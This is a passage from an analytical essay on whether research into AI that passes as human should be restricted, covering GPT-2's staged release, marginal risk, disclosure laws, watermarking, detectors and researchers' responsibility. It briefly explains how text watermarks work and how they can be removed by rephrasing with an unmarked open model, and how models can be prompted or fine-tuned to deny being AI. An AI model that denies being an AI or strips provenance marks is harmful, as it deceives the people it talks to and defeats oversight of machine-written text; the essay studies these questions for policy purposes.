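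Supporters of the staged release mostly praised the precedent it set. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, called the approach a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for the delay to help much, but that later projects might copy the method. Some companies had already done so. According to Crootof, Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that was no larger than models already available.

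Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time, later guessed in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The title of the Brown students' post, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, fits that guess.

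Their copy is also a rough test of whether withholding GPT-2 prevented misuse. Anyone could download a model of similar quality for more than two months before OpenAI released the full version, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse. So there was probably little misuse to prevent, at least by people OpenAI could observe. Clark writes that all the misuses OpenAI predicted eventually happened, but mostly with much better models, and after companies had made them easy enough for anyone to use.

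GPT-2 is small by current standards. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the open-weight model that passed in San Diego, has 270 times as many weights. Willison (2024) reports that by May 2024 the smallest GPT-2 could be trained in 90 minutes for $20. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and says that it now prefers to release systems gradually and learn from each one. Nolan (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, objected to this account. Brundage has a point, because gradual release with study at each step fairly describes what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

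It is also a little unfair to judge OpenAI's February 2019 decision in hindsight. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it at the time, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. If the danger had been real, a nine-month delay would have been a small burden by comparison. The false alarm shows that OpenAI misjudged this model, but it doesn't show whether withholding a more dangerous one would prevent misuse.

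### When publication helps the defenders

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for the way people who find a flaw in a program usually tell the company that makes it, wait for a repair and then publish. Many of OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, where experts tend to think that secrecy doesn't protect anyone for long.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether that reasoning applies to AI. Publishing a result helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Which side gains more depends mainly on whether a fix exists, how quickly it spreads, and whether attackers would have found the result anyway.

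The case for publishing is strong for software flaws. A company can often write a repair within weeks, the repair closes the hole completely, and automatic updates carry it to millions of computers. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws themselves. The case is weaker for door locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear attack.

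Machines that pass as human are closer to the door locks, because they exploit habits that people can't give up without losing something valuable, such as trusting a familiar voice or assuming that a friendly message comes from a friend. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often increase misuse more than it helps defenders, and will do so more often than publishing software flaws. However, they consider only security, so a paper that makes misuse worse overall could still do enough good to be worth publishing.

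A research paper most helps attackers of intermediate skill, because the least skilled can't apply it and the most skilled could have produced the result themselves. A new scientific insight is most useful to fairly expert groups, while published code helps less skilled ones and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

British experiments on persuasive dialogue found that models persuaded people best when told to supply evidence. A propagandist can apply that finding with one sentence in a prompt, but could also discover it by trying a few different prompts. Such research also helps defenders. In one study, an AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, which might lead a forum to limit how much a new account can post. The underlying weakness has no fix, because people ought to change their minds when someone offers them evidence.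 The method for training a small open model to persuade as well as a much larger one is more worrying, since it helps people who want to build a persuasive model and offers little to anyone trying to resist one. The researchers could publish their findings without releasing the trained model.

Weights are more useful to attackers because using them requires no insight and, with a simple interface, very little skill. Defenders can use the same weights to study the model and train detectors, as Cohen argued. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't fix copies that others have already downloaded. The balance of harm and benefit from releasing weights depends heavily on whether equally good ones are already available.

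A study showing that people are fooled gives attackers the least help, since they can learn the same thing from their victims' replies. It helps defenders mainly by warning them, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant once everyone knows about the danger. A study's details can matter more than its main finding. A fraudster who reads that the San Diego judges did best by typing nonsense can add a line to a prompt within a minute to counter this, while a bank would need months to teach the trick to its customers. Experimenters who discover a new trick of this kind could tell banks and online platforms some months before publishing it.

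### Marginal risk

Because so much depends on what is already available, the harm that counts is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with publication − expected harm without it

Suppose that scammers using the best public model would cheat 1,000 people next year, and that publishing a new model would raise the number to 1,020. The marginal risk of publishing it is 20 victims. If the same model had appeared when scammers had only a scripted chatbot and could cheat 100 people with it, the marginal risk would have been 920. The risk is lower in the first case because scammers already have access to a strong public model.

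Existing tools can also make a new publication more dangerous. Software that opens hundreds of accounts and runs a conversation from each is of little use to a fraudster without a convincing model to write the messages. Once such models have open weights, publishing that software gives fraudsters the part they lacked. Clark's remark about ease of use supports this, since a convenient interface with no scientific novelty may lead to more misuse than a clever paper.

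Judging each publication separately can seriously understate their combined harm. If 50 publications each raise the total harm by 2 per cent, each author can truthfully call the marginal risk small, but together they multiply the harm by 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. This is one reason to take seriously Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers ignore how likely someone else is to publish the same result, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The advice would be a mistake as a way of predicting harm, because one person's silence prevents very little if ten others are about to publish, but it works better as a way of choosing a common rule. Whether a researcher must also follow it when others would publish anyway is a question about responsibility.

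### The most optimistic laboratory decides

A shared rule is hard to maintain when any one group can break it. For example, five laboratories might each build the same model and estimate how much good or harm publishing its weights would do. If their estimates on a common scale were −20, −15, −10, −9 and +4, the average would be −10, and four laboratories would keep the weights private. The fifth would publish, making the weights public despite the other four's caution.

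This is the unilateralist's curse, a name associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody in the example is greedy or careless. The most optimistic estimate simply decides for everyone, and the more laboratories there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is too optimistic. Suppose that publication really would be harmful, and that each laboratory has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing the opposite. The chance that at least one of n laboratories publishes is then:

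1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one laboratory makes the mistake is 41 per cent with five laboratories, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. If the five laboratories agreed to follow the majority, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance would fall to just under 1 per cent.

Real laboratories' mistakes are likely to be correlated because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. They may all be wrong together, and a vote would not correct that. They can also learn from one another's decisions to withhold a model. A laboratory that knows nine others have built the same model and withheld it has good reason to doubt its own optimism. Leahy sought other people's judgement in a similar way when he invited objections before his planned release date. This kind of learning is harder between organisations that keep unpublished work private. Solaiman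 and colleagues wrote that they were mostly unable to find out how other groups' copies of GPT-2 were progressing.

In the GPT-2 case, one team's decision to publish ended the restraint of all the others. Calling that a curse assumes that publication was a mistake, but there is no sign that the Brown students' copy did any harm. When a publication would do good, many independent groups protect the public against one group's excessive caution. If ten laboratories each had a veto and the same 10 per cent error rate, at least one would wrongly block a harmless publication 65 per cent of the time.

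### What restriction could still achieve

The weights of at least one model that can pass as human in typed conversation are already public, so no restriction can now keep this ability from people who want to misuse it. Premise 4 therefore no longer applies to this ability. Restriction could still affect abilities that are not yet public, usually by delaying them.

Delay is worth most when defenders use the time. Suppose that a new model would cause a harm of h each month until defences are ready, that defenders need d months to prepare, and that the developer gives them t months' notice. If t is no longer than d, the harm before the defences are ready is:

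h × (d − t)

If a defence takes twelve months to build and its builders get nine months' notice, the public suffers three months of harm instead of twelve. But if no defence is possible, or nobody works on one, the delay only postpones the harm by nine months, along with the benefits of the research. During its own nine-month delay, OpenAI published a large collection of GPT-2's output for other researchers to study, and built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text. The company considered that rate too low for the detector to be used alone, so the delay allowed some preparation but did not produce an adequate defence.

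A single researcher's restraint is most effective when few others could do the same work. Dozens of groups can write a better persona prompt, but very few have a new method that makes a small model far more persuasive, or ten years of someone's private messages to use in imitating them. A researcher who withholds a result like that might delay others by months or years. Withholding it does fairly little harm and is easy to reverse because, as Crootof points out, researchers can publish later but can't take a publication back. The drawback is that other scientists can't check a result they haven't seen.

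Even a very large company can't achieve much by holding back alone if its competitors are working on the same thing. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) notes that the developers of Google's chatbot Meena cited safety as a reason for not releasing it in 2020. Less than three years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

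An agreement among the leading laboratories could do more, because only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems. Speech is a good candidate for such an agreement, because judges in the spoken-dialogue test could still usually tell the machine from the human. Laboratories could agree to hold back any system that passes as human in speech until banks stop treating a customer's voice as proof of identity. Banks could make that change, and they would have a reason to make it quickly.

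*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model during a staged release. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would deny them access. The board could also help with what Crootof calls the pretext problem, where a company may claim to be protecting the public when it is really protecting a commercial secret. If the board has seen the model, it can judge whether the company's fears are credible.

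Leaks or defections could defeat such an agreement. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days. A laboratory that refuses to join could win customers from those that wait, and one laboratory that releases its weights openly would end the delay for everyone.

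Only a law can impose the same waiting period on every laboratory in a country, so that careful laboratories don't lose business to careless ones. But it can't bind laboratories abroad, and it would have to keep up with the falling cost of training. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, a 200-fold drop. If costs kept falling at that rate, a system that costs $200 million to train today would cost $1 million in five years. A licensing rule for the few most expensive projects would then miss many groups able to train an equally capable system, unless lawmakers kept lowering the threshold until it covered universities and small firms.

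Another reason Clark is wary of licensing is that governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He had moved to Anthropic by the time he wrote this, and the company would need a licence, but the concern is reasonable. It applies less to a waiting period that covers one new ability and ends on a fixed date. A ban on models that can hold a convincing typed conversation would be much harder to defend, because honest users would lose access while others kept using downloaded copies.

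## Whether milder measures would be enough

Premise 5 is that no measure milder than restricting the research would prevent the harm. Ethicists who study dangerous biology look for milder measures along what they call the dual-use pipeline, which has three stages. Scientists make a discovery, the discovery reaches people who would misuse it, and those people use it successfully. Someone can intervene at each stage. A funder can refuse a project, a journal can leave out a method, and a government can vaccinate its population so that a released virus kills fewer people.

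Restricting research acts at the first two stages, while most of the milder alternatives act at the last, when the model already exists and someone has decided to misuse it. No single measure has to be perfect, because an offender has to get past all of them. If three measures each stop half the offenders, independently of one another, only one offender in eight gets through. But if the same half can evade every measure, the second and third add nothing. Milder measures therefore work best when they have different weaknesses.

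### Disclosure laws

The most direct alternative is to make machines identify themselves, and several laws now require this in some form.

| Rule | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Companies must design chatbots and agents so that people know from the first contact that they are dealing with a machine |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | Companies must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video |
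| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a disguised bot to deceive Californians in order to sell them something or influence their votes |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Operators must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind known minors every three hours |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Services must visibly label text from programs that simulate a person, and put hidden labels in file data |

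China's measures let a service supply unlabelled text to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, provided the service keeps a record for six months. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China also proposed rules for human-like AI services, including a requirement to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The European rule covers the widest range of conversations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. A chatbot must disclose that it is an AI no later than the first contact, and again whenever someone asks. In riskier settings, such as AI companions or financial advice, it will probably have to repeat the notice. A line in the terms and conditions or calling the program an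 "assistant" is not enough disclosure. A charity in the EU therefore could not lawfully run the support line where "Sam" admits to being an AI only if a caller asks.

Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Such fines are a serious threat to a firm with offices and customers in Europe, but a fraud gang that already risks prison is unlikely to label its messages because of them.

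Article 50(1) also applies only when an AI system interacts with people directly. It does not cover a worker who copies a model's replies into a dating app, or a customer service agent who drafts an answer with an AI tool. Social media companies that only carry other people's posts have no duty under the Act, although the European Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

A separate rule requires publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains that the rule is narrow because it doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. It would have required few labels from the Russian front organisation in Latin America, whose employees wrote much of its material themselves.

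The Act includes an exemption for research. One of the Commission's examples is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI system from a human. In such a study, the researchers don't have to tell participants that they are talking to a machine or mark its output, although the usual standards of research ethics and data protection still apply. The exemption doesn't cover offering the same system to the public for another purpose. European lawmakers have thus chosen to regulate how people use machines that pass as human without stopping scientists from studying them.

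### Whether labels weaken the message

Disclosure may do little good for political arguments, because a message labelled as AI-written seems to persuade people just as well as an unlabelled one. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The message shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although almost 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it.

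The experiments on conspiracy theories mostly agree. Boissin and colleagues detected no effect of disclosure, and the gap that Ballot and colleagues found was probably exaggerated.

Labels may have more influence on what people choose to read. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI made it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Participants in an experiment have to read the message, while someone scrolling through a website can skip anything with a label.

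An AI label should matter most when persuasion depends on pretending to be human. A label doesn't change the merits of an argument for a tax cut, but it would stop a thousand bots from posing as a thousand angry taxpayers, and few people would send their savings to an online fiancée labelled as AI. The operators of such bots have the most to lose from a label, so they will try hardest to avoid one.

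Honest labelling could even help operators who hide their bots. Suppose that 950 people and 50 bots post on a forum, and that 40 of the bots start labelling themselves. The share of unlabelled accounts that are bots falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so readers have better reason to trust an account without a label, but the ten bots still hidden are the ones most likely to be used to exploit that trust.

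### How word choice can carry a watermark

Anyone can delete a visible label, so the EU also requires a hidden one. In text this is usually a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. After "The weather today was cold and", a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The result still looks random to a reader, but someone who holds the key can check how closely the words match the choices the key would have produced.

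In a simplified version, the key sorts the possible next words into two equal groups and prefers one of them. Text written without the key will contain a preferred word about half the time. Suppose that marked text does so 60 per cent of the time, because many words leave the model no real choice. If m of the n words in a passage are preferred ones, the number of standard deviations above chance is:

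z = (m − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

A marked message of 50 words would have about 30 preferred words, which gives a z of 1.4. Unmarked text would have 30 or more by chance about 10 per cent of the time. A marked article of 500 words would have about 300, which gives a z of 4.5, and unmarked text of that length would have 300 or more only about once in 200,000 times. A checker can therefore be confident about an article but not about a chat message. The mark is weaker in factual passages than in ordinary prose, because often only one word is correct.

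Watermarking does honest users little harm. Google DeepMind, which published the method that Anthropic adapted, compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference. A watermark can embarrass honest users, however. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude only tidies or translates. According to Anthropic, light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The tenant who used a model to expand a few words into a letter to a landlord would also produce marked text.

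Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code, which companies can follow to show compliance, exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking. That is about 150 words, longer than most messages on a dating site. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a broader policy of marking all text from supported models. If short messages are marked, an investigator could pool a suspect's messages, since ten messages of 50 words contain as much evidence as one article of 500.

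People who receive messages can't yet check for themselves whether a language model wrote them. Anthropic's text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers, and to some business customers. Limited access makes it harder for a fraudster to keep rewriting a message until the detector misses it, but it also means that a daughter worried about the love letters her father is receiving can't check them. Even if she could, a negative result would not prove that a person wrote them, because each company's detector recognises only that company's key.

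### Why open weights defeat the watermark

The software that picks each word also applies the watermark. A company controls that software when it runs a model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the watermark. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the Code suggested addressing this by having developers build marks into the weights during training. This would help honest firms that build products on open models. But nobody can add marks to the copies of LLaMa-3.1-405B that people already have, and an offender could try to weaken a built-in mark through further training.

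Article 50 applies to finished systems such as chatbots, so it does not directly cover a company that publishes only a model's weights. Its duties fall on whoever turns the weights into a product. If that person is a fraudster working on a private machine, the regulator cannot easily find them.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic have all signed the Code, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three Chinese companies that release open-weight models, are not on it. They still have to obey the Act when they offer a chatbot in Europe, but they have not promised under the Code to build marking into their products.

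Offenders can also combine marked and unmarked models. Raschka points out in *Claude text watermarking* that an unmarked model can rephrase marked text and remove the watermark, though the text may get worse. An operator could have the best commercial model plan a conversation and an open one write the final wording. Watermarks will mainly catch people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them. That may be a fair number, since several of the operators OpenAI and Anthropic caught used ordinary commercial accounts.

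### Detecting texts and detecting campaigns

Other detectors need no key because they look for habits of style, such as phrases a model uses often. In January 2023 OpenAI released one that caught 26 per cent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Commercial detectors have since become much better on long passages. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best of those they tested made almost no errors on long passages.

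Machine-written text is harder to detect in short posts. Pagan and colleagues achieved roughly 75 per cent accuracy on one-sentence replies. If a detector were right 75 per cent of the time about both human and machine messages, then on a forum with 950 messages from people and 50 from machines, it would flag about 238 of the people's messages and 38 of the machines'. Six out of every seven flagged messages would be from people, so a platform that deleted them all would do more harm than the bots.

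Investigators can detect AI-generated campaigns better by looking at many messages together. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted messages written by a GPT model in real streams of posts, scored each post with a detector, and then grouped the scores by user, time and topic. The planted campaigns showed up clearly. In real posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the same method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This result is less certain because nobody knows which of those accounts used AI.

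Grouping posts by account makes detection more accurate. Suppose the 75 per cent detector reads 40 posts from each account, and an investigator flags any account with at least 20 suspicious posts. If the detector's errors were independent, the investigator would wrongly flag only about one human account in 1,700 and miss almost no machines.

A detector's errors are not independent, because someone whose ordinary style resembles a machine's will be flagged repeatedly. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may be fairer, but this is a good reason not to close an account over style alone. Accounts that open on the same day, share the same links and post in the same order give better evidence. This evidence is available even if the operator uses an open model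 that imitates human slang perfectly, but not if the operator needs only one account.

### Models that admit what they are

Developers can also train a model to admit that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. A model playing a patient for a medical student to interview would be useless if it said partway through that it was a language model, so it has to judge whether the question is part of the role-play. Its instructions can easily change what counts as role-play, as they did when Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to pass as human.

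A company could make its model refuse more often when told to deny being an AI, though this would also block some fiction and research. It could also look for customers whose conversations often include the question "are you a bot?" and investigate how they use the model. Neither step would affect someone who runs open weights, since a modest amount of fine-tuning can teach a model to deny being an AI.

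Even a model that always told the truth would protect only people who asked whether they were talking to a machine, and most of the people whom Ballot and colleagues deceived apparently never suspected anything. A fraudster who copies messages by hand between the model and the victim can also answer that question without passing it to the model.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A website could ask people to prove that they are people instead of trying to detect machines. In a proof-of-personhood system, an issuer such as a government office first checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's phone then creates a secret number and sends the issuer a disguised version, which the issuer signs without seeing the number.

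When the person opens an account, the phone sends the website a mathematical proof that the phone holds a signed secret, and a code calculated from the secret and the website's name. The proof shows that the visitor has a valid credential, and the code shows whether that credential already has an account there. Neither reveals the person's name. Because the codes for different websites don't match, two websites can't use them to link a person's accounts.

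Limiting each person to one account, verified by a credential, would make fake crowds more expensive. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about a thousand accounts, so under this rule it would have needed a thousand people's credentials. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, the total would be $20,000, which might deter a small agency but not a government. A romance fraudster needs only one account at a time, and the credential shows who opened an account, but not who writes the messages.

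Critics object that everyone would give up some privacy under the system because of what a few people do. The issuer has to know who its applicants are even if websites don't, and a government that controlled the issuer could refuse credentials to its opponents or demand changes that would identify them. Some schemes use biometric data instead of documents. Worldcoin, now called World, scans people's irises, and people can't replace a stolen iris pattern as they can a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data there.

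A strict system would also shut out people with no papers or no suitable phone, including many refugees and homeless people. Allowing several issuers would help, but someone could then get a credential from each, so five issuers might let one person open five accounts. Websites could make the credential optional and show a badge beside verified accounts, but readers might then treat every account without a badge as a bot.

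Credentials for AI agents would burden fewer people than proof of personhood. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold verified details of an AI agent, including its identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. A bank could then recognise an honest customer's agent. But an agent posing as a person would not show its credential, so such credentials can't replace proof of personhood where the danger is impersonation.

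### Accounts, payments and prosecution

Some measures work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A platform can limit how many strangers a new account contacts and how much it posts in a day. Companies that sell access to models can ban people who misuse them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but those people can switch to an open model the same day.

Fraudsters also have to collect the money. Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most victims who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives both banks a reason to delay a suspicious payment, even if the victim still believes the messages. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, so some gangs will ask for those instead.

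Police and prosecutors can go after the operators. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running compounds where forced labourers carried out investment scams, and they sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. A case on that scale could prevent more fraud than any watermark. But prosecutors need evidence and another country's help to arrest suspects abroad. They can do little about propagandists who work for a government that protects them.

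### What is left for restriction to do

Developers' disclosures, watermarks, honesty training and account bans all depend on a company that controls the model. Someone who runs open weights on a private machine escapes all four, so more measures like these do little to stop a determined offender. Account limits, payment checks and prosecution don't depend on control of the model, and they target tasks that language models have not made much easier, such as finding an audience and collecting money.

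These measures are weakest against small operations that need neither many accounts nor a payment. The operators who copied a real activist's account and talked to the activist's contacts inside Iran needed only one convincing account, and they wanted information, not money. The best defence in such cases may be for the contacts to confirm the person's identity through a second channel, such as a phone call, before sharing anything dangerous. That defence will weaken if models learn to pass as human in speech.

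For typed conversation, premise 5 is mostly false. Restricting research can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but milder measures can still prevent some of the harm those models do. How much is unknown. The EU's rules have applied for only four months, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement will depend on national authorities having adequate resources.

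The premise is stronger for abilities that are not yet public, because downstream defences take a long time to build. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its transparency rules began to apply two years later. A laboratory can withhold a model's weights on the day it decides to. If it releases them, anyone who downloads them can ignore every safeguard that depends on the developer. Milder measures therefore reduce the need for restriction but do not remove it. There is still a reasonable case for delaying the release of particular weights or code while defenders prepare, but a poor one for stopping research on conversation altogether.

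## Whether researchers answer for what others do with their work

Even if delaying a model's release would prevent harm, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to delay it. Premise 6 is that those who do or govern research have a duty to prevent such harm. The usual reply is that the fraudster is to blame for a fraud. The researcher who improved the model stole nothing, and the victim would still have the money if another adult had not chosen to lie.

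The reply has some force. If researchers answered for every crime that their work made easier, nobody could safely publish a map or a chemistry textbook. But it works only if blaming the fraudster more means blaming everyone else less. The philosopher Seumas Miller gives a counterexample in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), a collection of essays mainly about research that could help people make weapons. Five men each stab a sixth man once, and he dies. No single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him, yet all five men are fully responsible. The example shows that one person's guilt doesn't cancel another's. It doesn't show that researchers are guilty, since the five men meant to hurt their victim and most researchers mean no harm.

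### The practice patient and the fraudster

Suppose a researcher trains a language model to play a patient so that medical students can practice, and posts the weights online. A fraudster then downloads them and uses the model to pose as a lonely widow. How responsible the researcher is for the fraud depends on at least four things.

One is whether the researcher could have foreseen the fraud. John Forge, another contributor to the collection, compares scientists to a railway guard, who is responsible for a carriage door left open, unlike a passenger on the platform, because checking the doors is the guard's job. Forge thinks looking ahead is part of a scientist's job because science affects people so deeply. He doesn't expect Newton to have foreseen every use of the theory of gravitation. But on the eve of the Second World War, Frédéric Joliot-Curie published nuclear data after his fellow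 physicist Leo Szilard had urged him not to, and Forge calls this irresponsible, even though the data were wrong and apparently didn't interest Nazi scientists.

Researchers who make models more human-like are closer to Joliot-Curie's position than to Newton's, because they can foresee that a fraudster might download the weights, even if they can't know which one. OpenAI feared impersonation and phishing as early as 2019, and Hasan and colleagues admitted that they could not directly prevent misuse of their human-like models.

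The seriousness of the harm also matters. Miller defends a "no means to harm" principle, which forbids foreseeably giving people the means to do great harm if they will do it given the chance. It has exceptions, such as arming the police. The maker of a practice patient would have little to answer for if pranks were its worst use. Losing a pension is much worse than a prank but not as bad as an epidemic, so the benefit needed to justify the risk could be smaller than it would be for an epidemic. Forge limits dual use to weapons because he thinks other harmful uses would be more controversial, so anyone who applies his conclusions to chatbots goes further than he does.

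The researcher's work may also contribute to the crime directly or only remotely. The fraudster could use the practice patient's weights to do most of the writing. A paper on how models keep track of long conversations might eventually help the same fraudster, but only after other people had built the method into a product and adapted it. Miller accepts that people may have no responsibility for a harm that is improbable, distant and dependent on many other people's choices. This excuses much general work on conversation, but not releasing a model trained to seem human.

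Finally, the researcher's intention matters. Someone who builds the widow for fraudsters is their accomplice, unlike someone who wants to train doctors. The philosopher John Mackie held that people are responsible only for what they intend, which he called the straight rule. Forge rejects this rule because people routinely hold one another responsible for what they foresee. A landlord who lets a flat with a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide doesn't intend to poison the tenant, but no court would accept that as a defence. Good intentions make the researcher less blameworthy, but they don't settle whether the release was justified.

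### The doctrine of double effect

Some writers treat dual-use research as a case of double effect, a doctrine that goes back to Thomas Aquinas. He held that a private person may never kill intentionally, but that someone who fends off an attacker can intend only to survive while foreseeing that the attacker may die. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

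1. The act itself is good or morally neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The act produces the good effect directly, without using the bad effect as a means.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

In the same collection, Suzanne Uniacke gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who swerves away from children on a crossing, towards a single pedestrian. If the pedestrian escaped, the driver would still have achieved everything they intended, so the injury was not part of the plan. Using a bystander as a human shield to protect the children would be different, because the harm would then be the means of saving them.

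The release of the practice patient easily meets the first three conditions. Posting weights is not wrong in itself, the researcher doesn't want the fraud, and the fraud is not what teaches the students. The remaining questions are whether the benefit is large enough and whether the researcher could have achieved it more safely. Fuller statements of the doctrine require people to avoid the bad effect if they can still achieve the good one, so the driver should at least sound the horn. A researcher who could send the weights to medical schools on request, but posts them for everyone because it is less trouble, can't use double effect as an excuse. Neither can an experimenter who wrongfully deceives people to find out how easily they are deceived, because the deception is the means to the result.

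Uniacke does not regard dual-use research as a standard case of double effect. In the standard case, the driver is almost certain to hit the pedestrian and will do so directly. A researcher often can't estimate the chance of misuse, which also depends on someone else's decision. Uniacke compares two people to find out whether that decision frees the researcher from responsibility. One refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that they will torture a hostage. The other takes a job as a bartender, knowing that a customer will almost certainly drive home drunk one day. Only the bartender, by serving the drink, supplies something that the other person needs to do the harm.

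Uniacke concludes that people must answer for what someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or the opportunity, and that they have a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent it. The researcher who posts the practice patient meets both conditions. But a bartender can meet this duty by refusing to serve drunk customers, without closing the bar, so Uniacke's argument supports precautions more clearly than it supports giving up the research.

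### Forge's stricter duty

Forge asks more of scientists. He follows Bernard Gert's moral theory, in which people must obey rules against causing harm unless they can justify an exception, but are only encouraged to prevent harm. One reason for the difference is that a person can avoid harming anyone but can't help everyone. Forge therefore holds that scientists have a duty to avoid research with harmful outcomes, and that good uses can help to justify such research only if they prevent harm.

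For chatbots, this would count a therapy program's relief of depression but not the pleasure of talking to an invented friend. A tutor is harder to classify because the same lesson might teach a child fractions, which looks like a benefit, and save the child from failing at school, which looks like preventing a harm.

Forge also admits that supplying the means to do harm differs from doing it, and that treating the two alike needs a further argument. He gives one for weapons research, where the whole aim is to make tools for harming people. A practice patient has a different aim, so although its maker should have to justify releasing it, there is less reason to count only the benefits that prevent harm.

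His advice on publication is easier to apply. When open publication is too risky, he would share the results only with networks of respected colleagues. That would suit the weights of a practice-patient model, although newcomers and critics might find it hard to join.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A researcher could accept all this and still say that holding back would change nothing. The full argument is:

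1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if I had done it.
3. Doing the work is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, described a man whose situation the argument fits unusually well. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, and he can't find a job. An older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Utilitarians, who hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, would tell him to accept.

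The first two premises are seldom this secure in practice. Outsiders did replicate GPT-2 before OpenAI had fully released it, but a rival's result may come later or be worse. Suppose that a new tool would let fraudsters cheat an extra 100 people a month for two years, or 2,400 in all. If its inventor holds back, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else will publish the same tool six months later, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody will. The expected number of people spared is:

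0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 2,400 = 960

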